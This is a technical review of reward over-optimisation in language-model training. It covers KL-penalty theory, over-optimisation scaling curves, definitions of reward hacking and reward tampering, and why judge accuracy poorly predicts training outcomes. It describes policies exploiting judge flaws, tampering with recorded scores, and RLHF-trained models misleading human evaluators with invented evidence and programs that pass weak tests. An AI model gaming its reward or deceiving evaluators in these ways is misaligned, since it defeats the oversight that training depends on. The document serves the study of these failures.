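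$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is a loss that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this interpretation, a judge's error is false evidence, and a smaller β gives it more weight.

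Suppose that a policy answers a question correctly half the time and the judge gives these answers a reward of 1. Another 10 per cent of its answers are wrong but fluent, and the judge overrates them at 1.5. The remaining 40 per cent are wrong in ways the judge recognises, and earn 0. The formula gives these results:

| β | Correct | Wrong but fluent | Other wrong | Average proxy reward | KL divergence |
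|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1 | 61.6% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 0.72 | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 40.1% | 59.3% | 0.6% | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0.0% | 1.48 | 2.11 |

Mild pressure helps, because most of the probability it moves comes from answers that the judge correctly marks as wrong. The share of correct answers peaks when β is about 0.72. Once β falls below about 0.32, the policy is right less often than it was before training. The average proxy reward keeps rising down the whole table, so a developer who watched only that number would miss the decline in accuracy.

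The relative frequency of two answers a and b at the optimum depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde r(x,a)-\tilde r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Because the gap enters through an exponential, the rarity of a flaw offers limited protection. The fluent wrong answers, which start at one in ten, overtake the correct ones when β drops to about 0.31. If they had started at one in 10,000, the threshold would be about 0.06, so making the flaw a thousand times rarer lowers the threshold only about fivefold.

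In practice, though, training moves towards the optimum in steps, and the judge can reward only answers that the policy generates. With groups of 64, an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in only about one group in 160. A run may therefore end before the policy generates an answer that exploits a rare flaw in the judge. If it does generate one, each update that rewards the answer makes it more likely to appear again.

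The size of the judge's error matters too. If the judge gave fluent wrong answers a score of 1.1 instead of 1.5, the policy would be correct 76 per cent of the time at a β of 0.25, instead of 40 per cent, even though both judges rank the three kinds of answer in the same order. Lamparth and colleagues note more generally that two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair of answers and still produce different policies.

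### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in real policies. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold model*, as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and kept a tenth for testing. On the rest, they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored its answers with the gold model during training.

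They also tried *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence of the chosen answers from ordinary ones is log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000.

In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold reward:

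$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how quickly the gold reward improves and b how strongly over-optimisation erodes the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

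Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to data rather than deriving them. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not expect it to hold very close to the start. They chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

In reinforcement learning, a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline, because b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew while a stayed nearly constant. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

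Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. This comparison covers only two policies, both from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate their judge.

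Normally distributed random error would not produce the decline on its own. If the judge's score is the true reward r plus independent noise z, and both follow a normal distribution, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)+\operatorname{Var}(z)}$$

points of true reward. When the noise varies as much as the true quality, that is half a point. The policy gains less than its score suggests, but it never gets worse. Since the gold reward did fall, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The noise may produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution would, or the error may depend on the kind of answer. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped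 helping.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that do not use a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. It measured quality by win rates in GPT-4's comparisons of answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

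Gao and colleagues had found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a preprint, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they expect the gain in true reward to grow as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The tests used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. It implies that returns from more comparisons diminish steeply, since going from a thousand to a million doubles log M but raises the limit on the gain by only 41 per cent. It also implies that a policy gains nothing by moving further than the data can support. The theory behind the formula assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally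 distributed. It sets a limit on the gain but does not predict how far performance falls afterwards.

The initial rise is not guaranteed either. Accuracy in Wang's runs with a judge of 3 billion parameters ended below where it had started.

The gold model adds further uncertainty because it is also a learned judge. The curves therefore measure how far one judge departs from another, and cannot reveal errors that the gold model shares with people or adds of its own. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a similar design with a large reward model as the true reward. They decided against training a policy directly on that model as an upper limit for comparison, because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

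### Frozen and updated judges

Researchers had already seen a policy exploit a learned reward in video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. A network learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. People kept judging new clips while the agent trained, so the network also learned about the agent's new behaviour.

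The researchers also trained the reward predictor only on comparisons gathered early on. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and its rallies were extremely long. This is probably because a beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so early clips would teach the predictor that missing the ball is bad but hardly anything about winning. The predictor could be accurate on those clips and still judge a better player's game poorly.

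Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games with human demonstrations, and again reported that the agent sometimes exploited the learned reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe curves from this work in which proxy and true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. An agent that finds a rare flaw by chance and then repeats it would produce such a curve, though other causes are possible.

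Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the judge. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward increases by

$$b\,d\,\log k$$

This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, which the paper did not test. Under these assumptions, retraining recovers part of the loss from unfamiliar answers but does not reduce the loss from random noise.

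### Whether the KL penalty is a cure

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold reward that a policy reached at a given KL divergence. Policies trained with different penalties followed the same curve and stopped at different points on it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping is useful, but it requires knowing when to stop. In the worked example, the best β is 0.72, and finding that value requires some measure of the true reward.

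Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a case in which even a very strict limit on KL divergence fails. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the starting policy produces answers with an enormous error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, or formally if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(\text{error} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

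and *light-tailed* otherwise. With heavy-tailed error, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward that hardly differ from the starting model and are no better by the true reward.

For example, suppose that rewards above t occur with probability t⁻³ under the starting policy. A policy can add at least 10 points to its average reward by writing answers worth over 1,000 one time in a hundred. The starting policy writes such answers only once in a billion times, so the KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.15. The policy can gain the same 10 points by writing answers worth over a million just once in 100,000 times, which reduces the KL divergence to about 0.0003. It then behaves like the starting policy in all but one answer in 100,000, so it cannot be much better, even though its average reward is far higher.

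With light tails, this trick requires far too large a KL divergence. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, writing answers with rewards over 1,000 one time in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that when true reward and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

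They then tested two open reward models. One, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, scored random-token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The reward distributions looked roughly normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have required a KL divergence of over 13 and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. These results are evidence for light tails, but the tests measured rewards rather than errors, and no search can cover all possible texts. A judge whose score has fixed limits, such as a probability of "Yes", cannot have heavy-tailed error.

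The favourable result also requires a judge's errors to be independent of answer quality, so light tails alone do not make a judge safe. The worked example has only three reward values, so its errors are light-tailed, but the policy still ends up almost always wrong because the largest error falls on a wrong answer. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality also explains Gao and colleagues' curves. They illustrate it with a judge whose errors average zero at every level of quality, but which is noisy about middling answers and exact about very good and very bad ones. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling answers that the judge happened to overrate, so stricter selection cannot raise quality above the middling range. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

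### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers use "reward hacking" for behaviour that earns a high proxy reward and a low true one, but they draw the line in different places. Skalse and colleagues define a property of a pair of reward functions. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average rewards of a policy π under each, the pair is *hackable* when there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

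Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is less dangerous, because a worse plan sometimes scores the same as a better one but never scores higher.

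That second proxy is safe only because the robot follows fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, as a language model does, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. By this standard, practically every imperfect judge is hackable. This means that some change to the policy would raise the judge's reward while lowering the true reward, but Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that training may never find such a change.

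Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained policy with a base policy, usually the model before training. They require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which excludes scores that were never sensible measures of the goal. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, r) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, r)$$

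In the worked example, the true reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, and its correlation with the proxy reward before training is 0.64. Lowering β from 0.72 to 0.4 raises the proxy reward but reduces accuracy, which is over-optimisation. It counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only when β falls below 0.32, where the policy is less accurate than the untrained model.

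Their definition leads to a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation under the base policy, σ and σ̃ the standard deviations of the true and the proxy reward there, and ΔJ and ΔJ̃ the changes in their averages after training. For a policy that writes a single answer,

$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde J}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right]$$

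In the worked example, a β of 1 guarantees an accuracy gain of about 8 percentage points, and the actual gain is 11.6. At a β of 0.25, the guaranteed minimum change is negative, and accuracy falls. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the χ² divergence as the penalty because it grows much faster than the KL divergence when the policy favours answers that the base policy almost never writes.

In a test with a language model, the median true reward was 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation among the KL runs. The form of the penalty mattered more in a simulation of insulin treatment, where small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising unusual doses did not improve on the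 base policy with either divergence, but penalising unusual combinations of glucose level and dose did.

*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three forms: rewriting the code of the reward function, influencing the people whose feedback trains it, and manipulating its inputs. A policy tampers with the reward if it edits the file that stores the judge's scores, but not if it writes a fluent wrong answer to exploit a judge that is working as built. An answer containing a hidden instruction to the judge to award full marks is harder to classify.

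Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from the more general problem of a misspecified reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes both under reward hacking but separates attacks on the evaluator from attacks on its environment, such as rewritten tests. The distinction matters in practice because a more accurate judge does not help if the policy can change the recorded score.

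*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when every training reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, for instance by avoiding obstacles competently while heading to the wrong place. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this happens only if training is not varied enough or a second goal matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. If all the correct answers in a training set happen to be long, a policy graded with a flawless answer key may still learn to write long answers.

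Grading the same questions more accurately would not correct this policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective instead. It proves that a policy can nearly maximise average reward in training and still pursue the wrong goal afterwards, but that this cannot happen if the policy minimises its worst expected shortfall from the best achievable reward. Methods based on this idea were more robust in grid-world experiments, though they did not always find the intended policy.

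One way to tell a judge's error from goal misgeneralisation is to have the judge score the policy's failures on new questions. High scores suggest that the judge is wrong, and low scores suggest that the policy learned the wrong goal from rewards that may have been right. Both problems can occur together. For example, a judge that overrates confident summaries in mathematics may train a policy to add them to medical answers as well, even though the judge would penalise them there.

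## Why a judge's test accuracy does not predict the policy it trains

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy, which is the share of pairs in a fixed test set where it gives the better answer the higher score. However, a more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely, but the judge may be less accurate on the answers the policy comes to write than on the test set, and the policy may need more from the reward than a correct ranking.

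Accuracy also depends heavily on the test set. *Think Twice* (2025), a preprint on reward models that reason, lists scores of 93.8, 67.3 and 60.2 per cent for one judge, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on three benchmarks. This judge beats a much smaller InternLM2 reward model by six points on the first benchmark but trails it by seven on the third.

### Small average error, large regret

The *regret* of training on a judge is how far the trained policy falls short of one trained on the true reward. Low training error does not guarantee low regret, according to the subtitle of a paper by Fluri and colleagues that Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) cite in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.

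*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026, preprint) gives a small example of how this can happen. A policy can write one good answer, with a true reward of 0, or any of several bad ones, with a true reward of −1. The judge correctly scores the good answer 0 but gives the bad ones +1. Suppose the untrained policy writes a bad answer once in 1,000 times. The judge's mean squared error on that policy's answers is 0.004, and an audit of 500 answers would contain no bad ones about 61 per cent of the time. But the policy that maximises the judge's reward minus a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 writes a bad answer 96 per cent of the time.

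Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the regret. Let J be the KL-regularised objective computed with the true reward r, and let ρ be the distribution of answers in the audit. For a single question,

$$J(\pi^*_{r}) - J(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C\; \operatorname{Var}_{\rho}(r-\tilde r)$$

The variance measures the judge's error on the audited answers. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio π(y)/ρ(y) over all answers y and all policies π that are optimal for the judge's reward, the true reward or any weighted average of the two. C is large when an answer that was rare in the audit becomes common after training. The theorem assumes that the number of possible answers is finite, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that every answer the starting policy could write has some chance of appearing in the audit.

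In the example, the variance is 0.004, 1/(2β) is 5 and C is about 957, so the upper limit on regret is about 19. The actual regret is 1.6, of which 0.96 is lost true reward and the rest is the KL penalty. The limit is loose, but it shows why a tiny audit error is weak evidence of low regret when coverage is poor. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), another preprint, proves a lower limit on regret for policies learned from fixed data, in terms of coverage and average squared error.

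Auditing more of the policy's ordinary answers is an inefficient way to correct the judge. Suppose there are 1,000 different bad answers, and labelling one corrects the judge's score for that answer alone. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate that even after 1.8 million labels, the trained policy would, with 95 per cent probability, still write bad answers at least a fifth of the time. If the auditor instead samples answers that could become common after training on this judge or a similar one, about 20,000 labels are enough to correct all the errors with the same probability. A real judge would generalise from one labelled answer to similar ones, so both label counts are probably too high.

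Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a preprint on policy-gradient training, prove that errors on answers the starting policy rarely writes have a negligible effect. This seems to conflict with the result of Dandapanthula and colleagues, who assume that training continues to the optimum. Shang and colleagues instead fix a training time in advance, and their result requires the misjudged answers to be exponentially rarer the longer that time is. A judge with a rare flaw may therefore be safe in a short run and harmful in a long one, even though its accuracy on the audit set is the same.

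### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues warn that judges with identical rankings can produce different policies. This matters most when one judge's scores are very close together. Suppose the starting policy is right half the time and the KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.1. If a judge scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimal policy is right over 99.99 per cent of the time. If it scores them 0.51 and 0.50, the optimal policy is right only 52.5 per cent of the time.

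Multiplying the closely spaced scores by 100 would solve this problem. Rescaling is less useful when a judge's large gaps separate answers the policy writes from answers it never writes. For example, if a judge scores gibberish 0 and all fluent answers between 0.95 and 0.96, its scores vary widely on a test set containing both, but hardly at all on the answers of a policy that never writes gibberish.

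Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity the *reward variance*:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big]$$

Reward variance is the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's own answers to a question. When it is low, the training objective is nearly flat, so small changes to the policy's parameters hardly affect the average reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by a thousand therefore multiplies this lower bound by ten. The bound applies to raising the true reward as well as the judge's.

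They also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate judge trains it arbitrarily slowly, while some judge that misranks almost every pair trains it fast. The inaccurate judge can train the policy fast by scoring one good answer far above all the others, whose order then hardly matters. The proof treats the policy as a table with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, and it assumes exact gradients and very small steps. At almost any level of accuracy, some judges train the policy well and others badly, so the result does not imply that accuracy is harmful.

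To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five judges on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth judge ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between the scores. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them. The table shows three of the five mixtures, the sixth judge and ArmoRM.

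| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed judge raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate judges did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect judges worked better than training on ArmoRM, the true reward. That advantage was temporary, because with longer training on an imperfect judge the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Judges that were accurate on UltraFeedback but inaccurate on the policy's own answers were poor training rewards and tended to cause reward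 hacking.

After one pass over the training data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Only a handful of judges were tested, and Razin and colleagues had deliberately made one of them accurate but slow to train a policy, so the negative correlation is probably weak evidence about ordinary judges. They acknowledge that the relationship depends on which judges are compared.

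GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should reduce the problem somewhat by enlarging small gaps between scores, but also enlarges any noise in them. The main experiments used RLOO, which does not do this, though Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions apply to GRPO too.

Because the variance of a judge's rewards depends on the policy's answers, the best judge for one policy may be a poor one for another. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, whose scores on the benchmark RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own reward the most, but because it was inaccurate, this did not produce a larger gain in true reward.

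Some errors can even speed up learning. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and the rest have −1. If the mediocre answer is initially much more common than the best one, training on the true reward first concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer. Progress then stalls, because the gradient almost vanishes when one answer has nearly all the probability. Training with a judge that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1 avoids this stall, even though the error lowers the judge's accuracy on a test.

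They found a similar effect with a real language model whose answers had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier to satisfy at first, giving a reward of 0.5 for each constraint satisfied sometimes taught the policy only the easier one. The policy learned both when only answers that satisfied both were rewarded. Partial rewards worked well when the two constraints were about equally easy at first.

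### How well benchmarks predict training outcomes

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, corrupting a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as judges. For each judge, they measured what share of the gain from training on the true reward a policy could achieve by training on the judge instead. This share had a rank correlation with the judge's RewardBench accuracy of 0.61 when they used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and 0.75 when they used best-of-n sampling. Judges with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The design may also favour accuracy as a predictor, because the judges differed in the amount of random label noise in their training data, not in the kind of bias they had.

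If true reward were normally distributed and the judge's noise were independent and normal, accuracy would determine how much true reward each extra point of proxy reward brings. This gain would be half a point at 75 per cent accuracy and about 0.9 at 90 per cent. Wen and colleagues found judges that departed from this relationship. Among judges of similar accuracy, the gain hardly declined under stronger selection for some choices of true reward but declined noticeably for others.

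The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name. On most of its questions, a judge must pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks.

The result was different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the judges to train policies by PPO. Low benchmark scores were a rough sign of poor results, but judges scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring judges did much worse because they had started from a different model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful judge's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the judge.

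Best-of-n sampling avoids both problems, because the judge scores only the unchanged policy's answers and the selection depends only on how it ranks them. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. If a benchmark predicts best-of-n results well, that is therefore weak evidence that it can predict training results.

Other studies that trained policies found weaker correlations between a judge's accuracy on general benchmarks and the policy's performance. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a preprint, used 17 reward models to train the same policy with GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the results, and the relationship was not statistically significant. In *R-Align* (2026), a preprint on judges that write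 out their reasons, accuracy on the HelpSteer3 preference data correlated at 0.37 with performance after training. All those judges were between 73 and 76 per cent accurate, a range so narrow that a strong correlation would be unlikely even if accuracy mattered.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a preprint on creative writing, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found cases where the more accurate judge trained the worse policy. As a stand-in for true reward, they used a 32-billion-parameter language model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The policies learned by online direct preference optimisation, in which the judge compares new pairs of stories written by the current policy.

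The judges that reasoned agreed with the reference model more often at every size, but the judges that gave only a verdict trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The difference was statistically clear in five of the seven. Similarly, a version of one reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

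The reference model also gave only verdicts, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges, which would bias the comparison between the two kinds of judge. When Raychev and colleagues asked another language model to compare the policies' stories, it favoured those from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. Monotonous writing could also receive high ratings. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the best verdict-only run had the same opening line.

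### Measures that predict better

Accuracy still seems useful for rejecting bad judges, but less so for choosing among good ones. Malik and colleagues regard a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient, and Raychev and colleagues' results partly support this view. Training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge increased its accuracy from 60 to 83 per cent and raised the peak rating of the policies trained with it. By the end of the run, though, the policy trained with the original, untrained judge was slightly ahead.

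Changing the test can improve its predictions a little. Wen and colleagues increased the number of answers per question from two to five, which raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the measure. Testing judges only on answers from the policy's starting model did not consistently help. That conflicts somewhat with Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy on the policy's answers matters, but Wen and colleagues' judges all came from the same base model and differed only in label noise. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a preprint that reviews ways of testing judges, cites evidence that a judge's weakest results predict training outcomes better than its average.

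Shang and colleagues propose *harm-aware accuracy*, a measure that takes the policy into account. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a judge scores a worse answer above the better one. Harm-aware accuracy does not count the error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average reward, since training would usually make those answers less likely anyway. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative.

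Some papers report a much stronger link between judges' scores and training results. The study of cultural awareness introduces its own benchmark, CARE, on which accuracy explained over 60 per cent of the variation in training results. *R-Align* reports a correlation of 0.95 for a score that also takes the judge's written reasons into account. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a preprint on judging answers for individual users, claims that its benchmark tracks policy quality more closely than others do. All three results come from the developers of the benchmark or score. The CARE result may also be strong because the benchmark closely matches what the trained policies had to do.

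Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, a preprint, try to predict the trained policy itself. Suppose that a new judge's reward is a weighted sum of rewards r̃₁, r̃₂ and so on, and that developers have already trained a policy πᵢ on each of these. If every policy is optimal for the same KL penalty, then

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

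where wᵢ are the weights in the sum and the constant depends only on the question. One can estimate the weights from sample answers and combine the existing policies without any further training. The equation is exact only if the sum captures the new judge completely, so this method could miss a bias that none of the earlier rewards had.

Developers who have a trustworthy check can also compare it with the judge during training. *SeekJudge* (2026), a preprint on agents that operate a computer, scored every training attempt with both the judge and a rule-based test. With a judge called CUAJudge, the judged pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points over 75 steps, but the rule-based pass rate rose by only 5.1. With the preprint's own judge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points.

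However, a small gap between the two increases does not show that a judge trains a policy well. A third judge, OS-Themis, accepted fewer attempts than the rule-based test throughout. The pass rate rose by 7.9 points according to OS-Themis and by 5 points according to the rule-based test. This 2.9-point gap was the smallest of the three judges, but the rule-based improvement was about as small as with CUAJudge.

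## LLM judges as the reward: answers that convince without being correct

The agents trained with CUAJudge improved a little on the rule-based test. In some mathematics experiments, though, the judge accepts more and more answers while the policy's accuracy stays flat or falls. Most of these experiments use reference-free LLM judges, which are not given the correct answer.

Such a judge can check whether an answer's steps seem to follow and whether its result looks sensible. Most right answers pass these checks, but so do some wrong ones. Suppose a policy answers a hard question eight times and gets it right once, and the judge accepts the right answer and five of the seven wrong ones. GRPO then gives each accepted answer an advantage of about +0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73, so the update makes the five accepted wrong answers more likely along with the right one.

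Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-accept rate on wrong answers and m its false-reject rate on right ones. The judge accepts a share p of all answers, where

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p - a = (1-a)f - a\,m$$

The difference p − a measures how much the judge overstates the policy's accuracy. Training can raise p by making the policy right more often, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which increases f without changing accuracy.

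An earlier experiment found this effect in human evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer reading-comprehension questions and write programs, and paid 45 people to check the results. Evaluators had three minutes to check each reading answer and could see the passage and the model's argument. After the policy was trained with a reward model built from public chat preferences, they approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although accuracy had barely changed. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers they accepted rose from 47 to 70 per cent. With a reward model built for the task, it rose from 41 to 65 per cent.

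Training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The evaluators' false-accept rate on programs rose by 18 percentage points, even though they had ten minutes and could run the code. The trained models defended wrong answers to reading questions with invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' tests.

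### A policy trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. The policy wrote four answers to each GSM8K training question, and the same model accepted or rejected each one without seeing the answer key. Direct preference optimisation then trained the policy to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones. Zhou turned off the policy's step-by-step thinking so that it would make many errors for the judge to catch.

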